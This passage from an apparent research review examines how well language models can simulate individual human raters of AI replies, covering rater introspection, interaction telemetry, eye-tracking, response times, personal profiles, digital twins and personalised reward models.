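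These studies are only limited evidence against PersonaJudge, because people comparing identical stockings have no real difference to report, while two chatbot replies usually differ in many ways. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that participants may have been right that another cause mattered more, or may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They say their studies don't show that people could never report accurately.

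The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon took a more favourable view. Their book *Protocol Analysis*, which He and colleagues cite in support of their procedure, argues that verbal reports can be valuable data, especially when combined with other evidence. The replay in PersonaJudge fits this approach because it gives raters a record of what they did, so they don't have to rely on memory alone. But the replay can show only that a rater reread reply B, for example, and the rater still has to work out why. He and colleagues accept that the raters' comments may partly be rationalisations.

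Experiments on choice blindness give a stronger reason for doubt. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped some of the choices. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many confidently explained choices they hadn't made.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated this with replies from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Fifty crowdworkers each judged 20 pairs. On four of these, Wu then swapped the replies, presenting the rejected one as the worker's choice and asking them to justify it. The workers failed to report 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One worker had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other reply as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

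This shows that people can write a fluent justification for a choice they didn't make, but not that their usual justifications are false. The page showed only one reply, so participants had to remember the other. Participants who noticed a swap but didn't mention it counted as having missed it, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Some justifications described the reply the participant had originally chosen. PersonaJudge's replay showed raters their real choices, which should prevent this error.

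*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides more encouraging evidence. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. On average, a person's reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films.

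People also seemed to know something that their choices didn't reveal. Other participants saw all of a person's choices and earned a bonus for guessing the weights accurately, but their correlations were lower than the person's own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Accuracy varied widely between people, and none of the personality or ability measures that Morris and colleagues collected predicted it.

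The task was easier to introspect about than most judgments of AI replies. The screen listed the attributes, whereas a rater comparing two replies has to notice for themselves that tone or length matters. The researchers had also told participants to pay attention to how they chose. In the studies of homes, about half the people relied on a single attribute, although the average correlations stayed at 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded.

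The evidence suggests that people can often report which visible qualities they care about, but are poor at detecting influences such as a response's position. It also suggests a quicker procedure than the one in PersonaJudge. After 100 judgments, a rater could say once how much they had weighed length, tone and accuracy, instead of spending five minutes explaining each choice.

### Why a mistaken reason can still help

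A simulator needs reasons that predict the rater's choices, even if they didn't cause those choices. Suppose a rater chooses whichever reply sounds friendlier but believes that they choose the shorter one. If the shorter reply is also friendlier in 80% of pairs, a model that uses the rater's stated reason and always predicts the shorter reply will be right 80% of the time. In a new set of replies where length and friendliness are unrelated, its accuracy will fall to 50%.

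An experiment with model-written reasons gives this idea some support. Zhang, Gao and colleagues showed a model the human rating and asked it to explain how someone could have reached that rating. They removed any mention of the rating from the explanation, checked that the explanation still led to the same rating, and used the results to rewrite the guidelines. On the correctness of chatbot replies, tau rose from 0.354 to 0.376, slightly more than with ordinary traces. The average squared error also rose, from 1.92 to 2.28, so the models ranked the replies better but scored them less accurately.

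Spoken reasons might also help without revealing anything about the individual rater. For example, pointing out a factual error makes the demonstration easier to understand. PersonaJudge's data could be used to test this, because three people explained their judgments of each pair. Researchers could keep a rater's labels but replace their reasons with those of another rater who gave the same label to the same pair. If accuracy stayed the same, the reasons would be helping the model understand the replies, whereas a drop would mean they gave the model information about the rater.

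## Do clicks, reading time and mouse movements help?

Software can record how a rater decides by logging clicks, scrolls and pauses. This takes no extra time from the rater, whereas spoken reasons took about five minutes per judgment. But adding these logs to PersonaJudge's demonstrations made the predictions less accurate. Other studies suggest that a few summary measures, such as how often a rater switches between replies, could be more useful, mainly as signs of how sure the rater was.

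### What the model saw

He and colleagues converted each recording into a list of events, using 17 event types such as mouse movements, scrolls, pauses and key presses. Each event has a timestamp, and most have screen coordinates or the name of a page section. Here is an invented example in a similar format, for a rater comparing the two necklace replies. Times are in seconds, and a real log would probably be much longer.

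```
content_revealed  t=0.0
mouse_move        (180,240) to (205,410)    t=0.8   conversation
mouse_move        (205,410) to (760,190)    t=5.0   reply_A
scroll            t=14.0  down 360  height=1480  visible=520
wait              t=15.0  duration=8.0
mouse_move        (790,450) to (1180,210)   t=27.0  reply_B
wait              t=28.0  duration=9.0
mouse_move        (1175,300) to (770,430)   t=39.0  reply_A
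mouse_move        (770,430) to (1190,240)   t=44.0  reply_B
mouse_move        (1190,240) to (1010,820)  t=47.0  rating_scale
rating_selected   (1010,822)  t=50.0  prefer_B
```

The rater reads the conversation, then the long reply A, then the short reply B. They look at both again and choose B.

### Telemetry lowered accuracy

| Demonstrations contain | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.489 | 0.501 |
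| Labels and telemetry | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Labels and reasons | 0.505 | 0.537 |
| Labels, reasons and telemetry | 0.469 | 0.510 |

On harmlessness, adding telemetry lowered scores by about three points when the demonstrations contained only labels (p = 0.015) and by almost four when they also contained reasons (p = 0.022). Both drops were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The drops on helpfulness were smaller, and neither is in the paper's list of significant results. He and colleagues write in an appendix that reasons without telemetry did significantly better than reasons with telemetry on both tasks, but their list includes this result only for harmlessness.

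Adding telemetry to labels alone lowered prediction accuracy for most raters, but not all (15 of the 21 harmlessness raters and 13 of the 21 helpfulness raters). Settings with telemetry also failed to beat their base judge more often. On harmlessness, 16 of the 32 settings with telemetry failed to do so, compared with 5 of the 32 without it. On helpfulness, 9 failed with telemetry and 5 without it.

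### Why the logs might hurt

He et al. suggest that clicks and pauses are only indirectly linked to what a rater values, and that this link varies between people and tasks. The model also gets no log of how the rater reads the new pair. A log from an earlier pair, like a spoken reason, can therefore help only if it reveals something that applies to other pairs, and a nine-second pause on reply B probably doesn't.

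This explains why telemetry might not help, but a model could ignore a useless signal, so the drop in accuracy suggests that the logs also distracted the models. With eight demonstrations, a prompt could contain hundreds of lines of coordinates and only eight labels. Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant data.

If clutter were the main problem, the damage should grow with the number of demonstrations, but the paper doesn't report telemetry's effect separately for each number. One setting with telemetry used only a single demonstration and still scored 6.8 points below its base judge, a significant drop even after correction. So the damage doesn't seem to require many logs, although single demonstrations did poorly on harmlessness in general.

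The format may also be part of the problem. To calculate how long a rater spent on reply A, a model has to find each time the rater entered and left that section and add up the intervals. Because the raters worked on their own laptops, the same coordinates could mean different things for different people. The page also revealed its content in stages, so the order of events partly reflects the interface rather than the rater's habits.

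He and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to raw event logs and note that total reading times or counts of re-reading might work better. Swapping in logs from unrelated judgments would help separate the explanations. If accuracy stayed the same, the models were getting nothing from the real logs and the original drop in accuracy came from clutter. If accuracy fell further, the real logs contained something useful.

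### How people read two replies

In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues present PreferRead, a dataset that records how people read a pair of replies before choosing one. They took 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the Helpful and Harmless dataset and had 300 crowdworkers judge ten each, so each pair received three judgments.

All the text on the page was blurred, and participants had to move the mouse over it to read it. This solves a problem with ordinary mouse logs, where the pointer can rest on one reply while the participant reads the other. The software recorded when the pointer entered and left each character, and the researchers used this to add up the time spent on each word. They dropped visits to a word that lasted under 160 milliseconds or over four seconds, because participants probably weren't reading during them.

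In 54% of trials, people returned to a section they had already left. They re-read the reply they went on to choose in 38% of trials, the prompt in 26% and the rejected reply in 25%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen reply last, perhaps to check it before answering. Most people re-read in some of their ten trials but not all.

Participants often didn't finish the replies. They skipped an average of 22 words in the rejected reply and 16 in the chosen one, mostly near the end. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people often recognise the worse reply early and stop reading it. If so, a simulator given both full replies may base its prediction on text that the rater never saw.

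Some reading habits went with agreement between raters:

- **Re-reading** was more common among people who agreed with each other (p = 0.001).
- **Going back and forth between the two replies** happened in 18% of trials and was more common among people who disagreed (p = 0.002).
- **Reading speed** averaged 338 milliseconds per word among pairs of raters who disagreed and 315 among those who agreed (p = 0.006).

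The share of words that people read made no clear difference.

These are associations, and the study doesn't try to predict anyone's choices. A confusing pair of replies could cause both slow reading and disagreement, even if slow readers are no less reliable than others. The differences are also small. Raters who disagreed moved between sections 2.56 times on average and those who agreed 2.42 times, a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations.

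The results are also hard to use for quality control. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging people who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure, but in their data re-reading was associated with agreement. Going back and forth between the replies looks like a better sign of doubt than re-reading in general.

### From a log to a few numbers

A developer could replace the raw log with measures like those in PreferRead. The invented log above gives these values:

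| Measure | Value | What it could reveal | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on each reply | A: 27 s, B: 15 s | Attention | Reply A is almost seven times as long |
| Share of reply A shown on screen | 59% | Attention, or early rejection | The rater may have seen enough to judge it fairly |
| Switches between replies | 3 | Doubt | Careful checking looks the same |
| Last reply visited | B | Preference | The label already gives the choice |
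| Time to decide | 50 s | Doubt | Long texts, slow reading and interruptions also take time |

The time a rater spends on a reply needs to be corrected for the reply's length. Reply A has 356 words and reply B has 53, so the rater spent about 0.08 seconds per word on A and 0.28 on B. The rater spent longer on A in total, which suggests more interest in it, but the time per word suggests that they skimmed it.

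A rater's decision time is hard to interpret without knowing their usual pace. Fifty seconds is slow for someone who normally takes 20 but quick for someone who normally takes 90. A useful summary for the simulator might therefore be "took twice as long as usual and switched between the replies three times". Nobody seems to have tested such summaries in PersonaJudge's prompts.

Behaviour is also a poor substitute for asking people what they prefer. In PRISM-X, behavioural signals and participants' stated preferences agreed on the top assistant only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

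### What eye movements reveal

Eye-tracking records attention more directly than mouse-tracking does. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 30 people, who each judged 60 pairs of AI-generated images. After each choice, participants rated their confidence.

For most of a trial, people divided their attention about evenly between the images. Their attention shifted in the last second, and by the moment of decision they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time. The last image a person looked at predicted their choice with 76% accuracy. A model using only the other gaze measures was 68% accurate, compared with 50% by chance.

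This accuracy is of limited use for simulation because the model predicted each choice from eye movements recorded during that choice, while a simulated rater has to judge pairs the person has never seen. For past pairs, the simulator already has the label, so knowing which image or reply the rater looked at last adds little.

The label doesn't show how confident a person was, but the number of times they switched between the two images distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy. Predictions from response time were 58% accurate, and always guessing the more common answer would be 55% accurate. People switched 0.38 times per second in low-confidence trials and 0.31 times in high-confidence trials, so the extra switches weren't only due to taking longer.

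A model with all 23 gaze measures scored 62%, worse than one with switches alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues think most of the extra measures mainly reflected how long the trial lasted. This somewhat supports giving a simulator one or two well-chosen numbers instead of a full log, although people may compare images differently from text.

In studies of reward models, "gaze" often means eye-tracking measures predicted from the text rather than recorded from readers. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) introduced a reward model that receives such measures for each word, including total reading time. A separate model predicts them because real eye-tracking data is expensive.

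In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues improved this method by spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, because readers also take in nearby words. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.8% on OASST1, a dataset of rated assistant replies; from 65.7% to 74.2% on another dataset; and from 59.5% to 62.6% on a third.

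The comparison model also used predicted gaze, so these gains come from representing gaze better and don't measure how much gaze helps. More importantly, the predictions depend only on the text, so they are the same for every rater and can't show how raters differ.

### How sure the rater was

Suppose a rater preferred B in two past pairs, choosing it after ten seconds in the first and after a minute and six switches in the second. The labels are identical, but the second preference was probably weaker. The time and switches give the simulator information about how certain the rater was, but not directly about what the rater likes.

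It can still help indirectly. If a rater strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they probably prefer B to C, even if they never compared the two. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use this example to argue that reward models should learn the strength of preferences. For PersonaJudge, knowing which choices were close might also show how large a difference a rater needs before they stop answering neutral.

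Psychologists often explain the link between time and strength with the drift-diffusion model. A person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary, +b for A or −b for B. On average, the evidence moves at a rate v, which is how much more the person values A than B. This gives

P(chooses A) = σ(2bv)

average time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is Bradley–Terry again, with 2bv as the difference between the scores. The second one adds information because choices stop changing once a preference is strong. With b = 1, here is what happens as v grows:

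| v | Chance of choosing A | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Raising the strength from 2 to 4 hardly changes the choices but roughly halves the time. If we count A as +1 and B as −1, the average choice is tanh(bv), and dividing it by the average time gives exactly v / b. Choices and times together therefore measure strength on a scale that doesn't flatten out when preferences are strong.

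This explains why the simplified language model in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* can fully adapt to a new kind of person when it receives response times along with choices, but not from choices alone. It receives each response time as a number attached to the choice, which is very different from a page of mouse coordinates.

### Tests with response times

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate what a population values on average. Choices alone may not reveal this average, as in the Pell Grant example. They estimate v from each person's choice and response time, then average the estimates. They prove that with enough data this gives the right average, even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice.

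One test of the method used choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later to estimate how much the average person cared about the amount and the delay. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the target, where 1 means the same direction, was about 0.998. A model that used only choices levelled off at 0.993–0.994. The angle between the estimate and the target was less than four degrees with the method, compared with between six and seven degrees with choices alone.

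The improvement is small, and the task is much simpler than judging AI replies. People can take in two payments at a glance, but they spend much of a chatbot comparison reading. The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary b. If some raters are more cautious than others, their slowness would look like weak preferences.

Kaufmann and colleagues make weaker assumptions. Their method, ResponseRank, compares response times only within a group of similar judgments, such as those by one rater. It ranks the judgments from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score differences. It uses the same Plackett–Luce formula as PRISM-X, but to rank comparisons instead of assistants.

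On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as many comparisons as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well. It did much worse when the researchers shuffled the times, so the times themselves were useful.

When the researchers tried the method on real response times from MultiPref, which has judgments from 227 crowdworkers, response time was not a useful sign of preference strength. MultiPref's raters also had to state how strong their preference was, rate several qualities and justify their choice, which may have hidden the link between time and strength.

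Agreement between raters worked better. When ResponseRank treated pairs with more agreement among the four raters as stronger preferences, the reward model gained 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. It gained only 0.6 points, which could be chance, when ResponseRank used the preference strength that raters reported. But agreement is a property of the group, so this result doesn't help much with simulating one person.

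So far, the case for using response times in judging AI replies rests mostly on theory, simulations and studies of simpler choices. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that response times take almost no extra effort to collect, which is a good reason to record them. A fairer test would use an interface where raters only choose between replies, and would subtract the time each rater normally needs to read replies of that length.

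### Privacy and consent

Telemetry requires no effort from raters, so they may not realise how much it records. PersonaJudge's format has fields for selected text, typed text and how long each key is held down. Typing rhythm can help identify a person, and de Langis and colleagues warn that mouse movements might too. Both teams obtained consent, and de Langis and colleagues anonymised their data before analysing it.

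Removing names may not be enough to keep raters anonymous in a simulator of individuals, which has to link many judgments to the same person. Echenique and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it doesn't use raters' identities, but it estimates only a population average. ResponseRank must link judgments from the same rater to build its rankings, but can discard those links afterwards.

The risk would be lower if a rater's browser calculated the five values in the table above and sent only those, because the developer would never receive the keystrokes or coordinates.

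## How much do profiles and self-descriptions add?

In most tests, a short profile hardly improves a model's predictions of a person's judgments, whether it lists their age, education and religion or is a paragraph they wrote about themselves. Long surveys and interviews can help much more, but the evidence for this comes from predicting answers to opinion surveys, not ratings of AI replies.

Researchers use four kinds of profile. For Maria, who preferred the long reply about the necklace, they might look like this:

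- Demographics: Maria is 52, has a degree and lives in Madrid.
- Stated values or wishes: Maria writes that an AI should give her all the options and let her decide.
- A long survey or interview: Maria answers 500 questions, or talks about her life for two hours.
- A summary of past choices: a language model reads ten of Maria's judgments and writes that she likes thorough, well-organised answers.

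A summary takes none of Maria's time if she has already rated some replies. The other profiles also work for someone who has never rated a reply.

### Demographics and stated certainty

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran an early test of short profiles in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*. GPT-4 read a person's profile and chose which of two options that person had preferred, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time on PRISM and 63.5% on OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to opinion surveys.

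The PRISM score is weak evidence that the profiles helped. By the paper's counts, GPT-4 was 72.7% accurate when it knew only a person's religion, practically the same as with the full profile. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two PRISM replies was often clearly better, so a judge could pick it without knowing anything about the person. Survey questions about opinions have no better answer in this sense, and on those the full profile raised accuracy to about 63%, from 59% with religion alone.

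Human judges given the same profiles did about as well as GPT-4. On 300 OpinionQA items, the majority vote of three crowdworkers was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. This suggests the main problem was that the profiles often had no bearing on the question. For example, it is hard to predict what someone likes to drink from the fact that they are a doctor.

Dong and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its certainty on a scale from 1 to 100. When it was highly certain, with 80 as the threshold, it was right 90.8% of the time on PRISM and 80.4% on OpinionQA. But it was highly certain in only 120 of 991 PRISM cases and 480 of 3,015 OpinionQA cases. On PRISM, its high certainty also seems to depend more on how easy the pair of responses is to judge than on how well it understands the person. When given only the person's religion, it was still highly certain in 92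 cases and right in 88% of them.

A later test used harder pairs, from the filtered PRISM data of Ryan and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B with the 2024 prompt and demographics scored 53.9%, compared with 54.4% without any profile. Demographics helped the smaller Llama models, by about three points for the 3-billion-parameter model and one point for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Writing a profile from past choices

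Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe, infers a profile from a person's past choices. It has three steps:

1. The model looks at a past dialogue and its two replies, guesses which reply the person chose and explains why. At this point it knows nothing about the person. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It does this for ten random subsets of the person's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same person.
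2. The model turns these explanations and choices into a short written description of the person, called a persona.
3. The model guesses the past choices again, this time with the persona in its prompt. The method tries another ten sets of examples and keeps the best one.

The final prompt contains the persona and the chosen examples. Better instructions can also help the model write better personas, so the researchers used an automatic optimiser to improve the instructions. Those tuned with the 70-billion-parameter Llama also helped the smaller models.

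The test used 378 PRISM users and 89 Chatbot Arena users. Across the whole benchmark, the median PRISM user had 22 comparisons and the median Arena user only seven. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Information in the prompt | PRISM, 8B model | PRISM, 70B model | Arena, 8B model | Arena, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 52.8 | 54.4 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Demographics | 54.1 | 53.9 | – | – |
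| Running notes on the user, like ChatGPT's memory | 54.2 | 54.2 | 58.1 | 57.6 |
| Persona | 55.0 | 53.8 | 59.2 | 53.7 |
| Examples | 54.9 | 57.8 | 55.1 | 62.0 |
| Persona and examples | 55.2 | 57.0 | 61.6 | 62.0 |

The 8B model's personas use the instructions tuned with the larger model. The margins of error are about one point on PRISM and four on Arena.

For the 70B model, examples alone did at least as well as examples with a persona, and a persona alone did slightly worse than no information. The persona looks more useful for the 8B model on Arena. Perhaps a stronger model can draw its own conclusions from the examples, and a persona that summarizes them only leaves out detail.

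None of these prompts came close to an ordinary reward model that was given no personal information. The 70B version, fine-tuned on ratings from the same dataset, scored 63.5% on PRISM and 71.5% on Arena.

The full method also beat the plain judge in 12 of 14 comparisons with newer Qwen, GPT and Gemini models, by at most about three points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of these models, it raised accuracy from 56.5% to 57.8% on PRISM but lowered it from 68.1% to 66.4% on Arena.

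The personas contain some information about the individual. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each persona matched its owner's statement. It found a match in 56% of cases for personas written by the 70B model, compared with 46–47% when the statement came from another participant chosen at random. Most of the personas' content was therefore probably general enough to fit many people.

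*UXBench Pro* (2026) used a similar control for profiles given to a language-model evaluator. Without a profile, the evaluator preferred replies written without the user's profile to personalised ones in 62.5% of comparisons. With the user's real profile, this fell to 54.8%. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of the drop, so about 4.4 of the 7.7 points depended on the profile matching the user, and the rest came from having any profile. Profiles therefore influence the evaluator, but these results don't show that they bring its judgments closer to the user's own. The paper also concludes that profiles and conversation history contain some of the same information, which would help explain why adding a persona to examples helps so little.

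### Five hundred answers about each person

Two large studies gave models far more information about each person. Both tested how well the models predicted people's answers in surveys and experiments, not their ratings of AI dialogue.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) studied digital twins, which are language models that imitate particular people using data about them. The participants had already spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. GPT-4.1 read each person's answers and took part in 19 new studies in that person's place. The participants also took part in these studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article.

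Accuracy here measures how close two answers are:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, then averaged the correlations.

| What the model knows | Accuracy | Correlation |
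|---|---|---|
| Full personal record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629 on accuracy because two random points on a scale are seldom at opposite ends. A twin given a person's full record closes 32% of the gap between random and perfect accuracy, compared with 28% for a model that knows nothing about the person. The difference in accuracy between using the full record and using demographics alone isn't statistically significant.

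### Why correlation can rise without accuracy

The correlation rose by more than a third when the twins had the full record instead of demographics, while accuracy hardly changed. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two demographically similar people who rate how little control they feel they have, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
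| Real answers | 2 | 4 | |
| Twins with demographics | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Twins with the full record | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The twins with the full record correctly show that the second person feels less in control, but both of their answers are one point too high. An error that is the same for everyone doesn't affect correlation, but it counts fully against accuracy. On a real outcome of this kind, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

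Which measure is better depends on the use. A developer who wants to find the users most annoyed by long replies only needs a simulator that ranks users in the right order. A simulator that predicts whether Maria will call a pair a tie also has to get the size of her preference right. A shared error is easy to correct with a few human answers, but no such correction could make the demographic twins distinguish between these two people.

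### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins differed from people. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than the human ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real person's answers (0.252).

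The second distortion is stereotyping. Although the twins had hundreds of other answers to work with, they were even closer to versions that knew only the person's demographics, at a distance of 0.132.

These comparisons probably make the twins look somewhat worse than they are. Human answers contain noise that no twin could predict, so two sets of model answers will tend to be closer to each other than to a person's. Good predictions also vary less than the answers they predict. If the best linear prediction correlates with people's answers at 0.5, its standard deviation is half that of their answers. Lower variation can therefore be correct when predicting individuals, though it is a serious fault when simulating a population.

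The third distortion, representation bias, is that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

The fourth is ideological bias. The twins reported more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts did, and they rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They also gave creative ideas lower ratings when told that a human had written them. A simulated rater with similar biases might rate AI-written text too highly, although this study didn't test that.

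The fifth is hyper-rationality. The twins knew facts that their human counterparts didn't and avoided some common errors of judgment. In a new experiment, they didn't show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. They did show it in a famous experiment, presumably because its published results were in the model's training data.

Better models may not solve the problem, because much of it seems to come from the data. The researchers trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that isn't a language model, on other participants' personal records and their answers to the same question. Even when trained on data from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't help, and the best set-up of all reached 0.232. Answers about personality and economic preferences may be weak predictors of whether someone will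 share a particular article.

### Interviews and repeat answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) got better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories, work, health and politics. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, along with a personality test and several experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

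The paper first appeared with results from GPT-4o, and a revision in November 2026 added Claude Opus 5.5. This is how often each model chose exactly the same answer as the person on 150 questions from the General Social Survey:

| What the model knows | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A paragraph by the person about themselves | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 64.9% | 69.3% |
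| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

Always predicting the sample's most common answer would score 59.3%, and participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The short self-descriptions were therefore practically useless here. Using the interview and survey together with demographics scored more than 12 points higher than using demographics alone.

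Opus, the newer model, scored about four points higher than GPT-4o in every row. But having the interview and survey instead of demographics helped both models almost equally, adding 12.1 points for GPT-4o and 12.4 for Opus. Opus seems to be better at guessing how people answer in general, but not much better at using the personal data. This is only one comparison, and GPT-4o had a more elaborate prompt, but it is a reason not to assume that current models would gain far more from a rater's profile than older ones did.

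A shorter interview might be almost as good. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the interview kept about three quarters of its advantage over demographics. A real interview a fifth as long (24 minutes) would have to cover as many topics as the full one to do as well.

Three of the paper's authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. According to the paper, the study's design, data collection and initial analyses predate the company.

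### Why the two studies reached different results

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. For example, to predict whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong, Park and colleagues' model was given the same person's view on sex between young teenagers. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. Even so, Opus found that in 200 transcripts, participants had stated the answers to about 10% of the remaining questions and had stated or implied the answers to 41%.

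It is fair for a profile to contain relevant information, but this makes the task easier than the one Peng and colleagues set, in which twins had to predict behaviour in new situations from personality scores. When Park and colleagues tested choices in games with real money, which the interviews rarely contained any hint about, the advantage disappeared. The average error was 0.27 of the scale with demographics, 0.29 with the interview and survey, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. Within each game, predictions from the interview correlated with people's choices at only about 0.11, lower than the average correlation in Peng and colleagues' study.

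The choice of denominator also matters. In their original plan, Park and colleagues divided a model's accuracy by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers. By this measure, Opus with the interview and survey scores 72.8 / 79.5 ≈ 92%. But the most common answer scores 59.3 / 79.5 ≈ 75% without any information about the individual. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between those two benchmarks the model covers:

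(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 67%

That is still a good result, though the true ceiling is probably a little above 79.5%.

The same division would make the digital twins look more impressive than they are. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test on the same panel in which twins were 72% accurate, or 88% after dividing by people's agreement with themselves. That implies a self-agreement of about 0.82. If it were the same in the new studies, twins with the full record would score 91%, but a model with no personal information would score 90%.

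The two studies' main correlations aren't comparable either. Park and colleagues report 0.86 for personality, but they correlate each person's five trait scores with the model's five predictions. A model can do well on this by predicting high scores for the traits most people rate highly, and predictions from demographics alone reached 0.73. When they correlated scores across people, as Peng and colleagues did, predictions from the interview reached 0.56. This is still far above Peng and colleagues' 0.197, so the way the correlations were calculated explains only part of the difference.

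Rich profiles also reduced most of the distortions in Park and colleagues' study. Given demographics, the model agreed with a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Given the interview and survey, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Rich profiles did not reduce the model's hyper-rationality in the money games.

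### A profile suited to rating AI replies

It's unclear which of these results would carry over to ratings of AI replies. In Peng and colleagues' study, correlations were lower when people judged whether something was good or bad and when different people saw different versions of a question, both of which are normal in rating replies. But they were higher for questions about how people interact with technology.

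If the match between profile and task matters most, a life story is probably the wrong profile for a rater. Maria could instead answer 30 questions about how much detail she wants, how she feels about refusals and whether she minds being corrected. PRISM has a simpler version of this, short statements of what people want from an AI. Kirk and colleagues combined such a statement with the user's demographics and a summary of the user's past choices in one of their prompts for a personalised assistant.

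Research on privacy gives some support for matching the profile to the task. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) used people's answers to questions about their privacy behaviour to write personas, which predicted up to 87% of their answers to other questions of the same kind. Accuracy varied by question. The personas were right for only 41 of 58 people when the question was whether an entertainment app could access a smart thermostat's history.

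## Does training on ratings work better than showing examples?

Training usually works better than showing examples, but mostly because it can use everybody's ratings. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two directly on real people's ratings of AI replies. On the PRISM dataset, a reward model trained on everyone's pooled ratings predicted 64.4% of choices correctly. A language model prompted with each person's past choices and a persona written from them predicted 63.7%, and the best personal reward model predicted 65.3%. Training on the individual's own ratings therefore added about one percentage point to the pooled model's accuracy.

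### How a trained model represents a person

A reward model turns a dialogue and a reply into a long list of numbers, which an output layer combines into one score. Developers can make the score depend on the rater in several ways:

- **Separate output layer:** each rater has their own weights for combining the list.
- **Learned vector:** each rater has a set of numbers, adjusted during training, that the model receives along with the dialogue.
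- **Shared reward plus adjustment:** all raters share one score, and each has a personal correction to it.

The last of these has the formula

r(x, y, u) = r₀(x, y) + w_u · φ(x, y)

Here x is the dialogue, y the reply and u the rater. r₀ is the shared score, φ is a short list of features of the reply, and w_u holds the rater's weight for each feature. Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth. Maria has weights of 1.5 and 0, and another rater, Tom, has weights of −1 and 1. The two necklace replies might then score as follows:

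| | Shared score | Detail | Warmth | Maria's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reply | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.35 | 0.3 |
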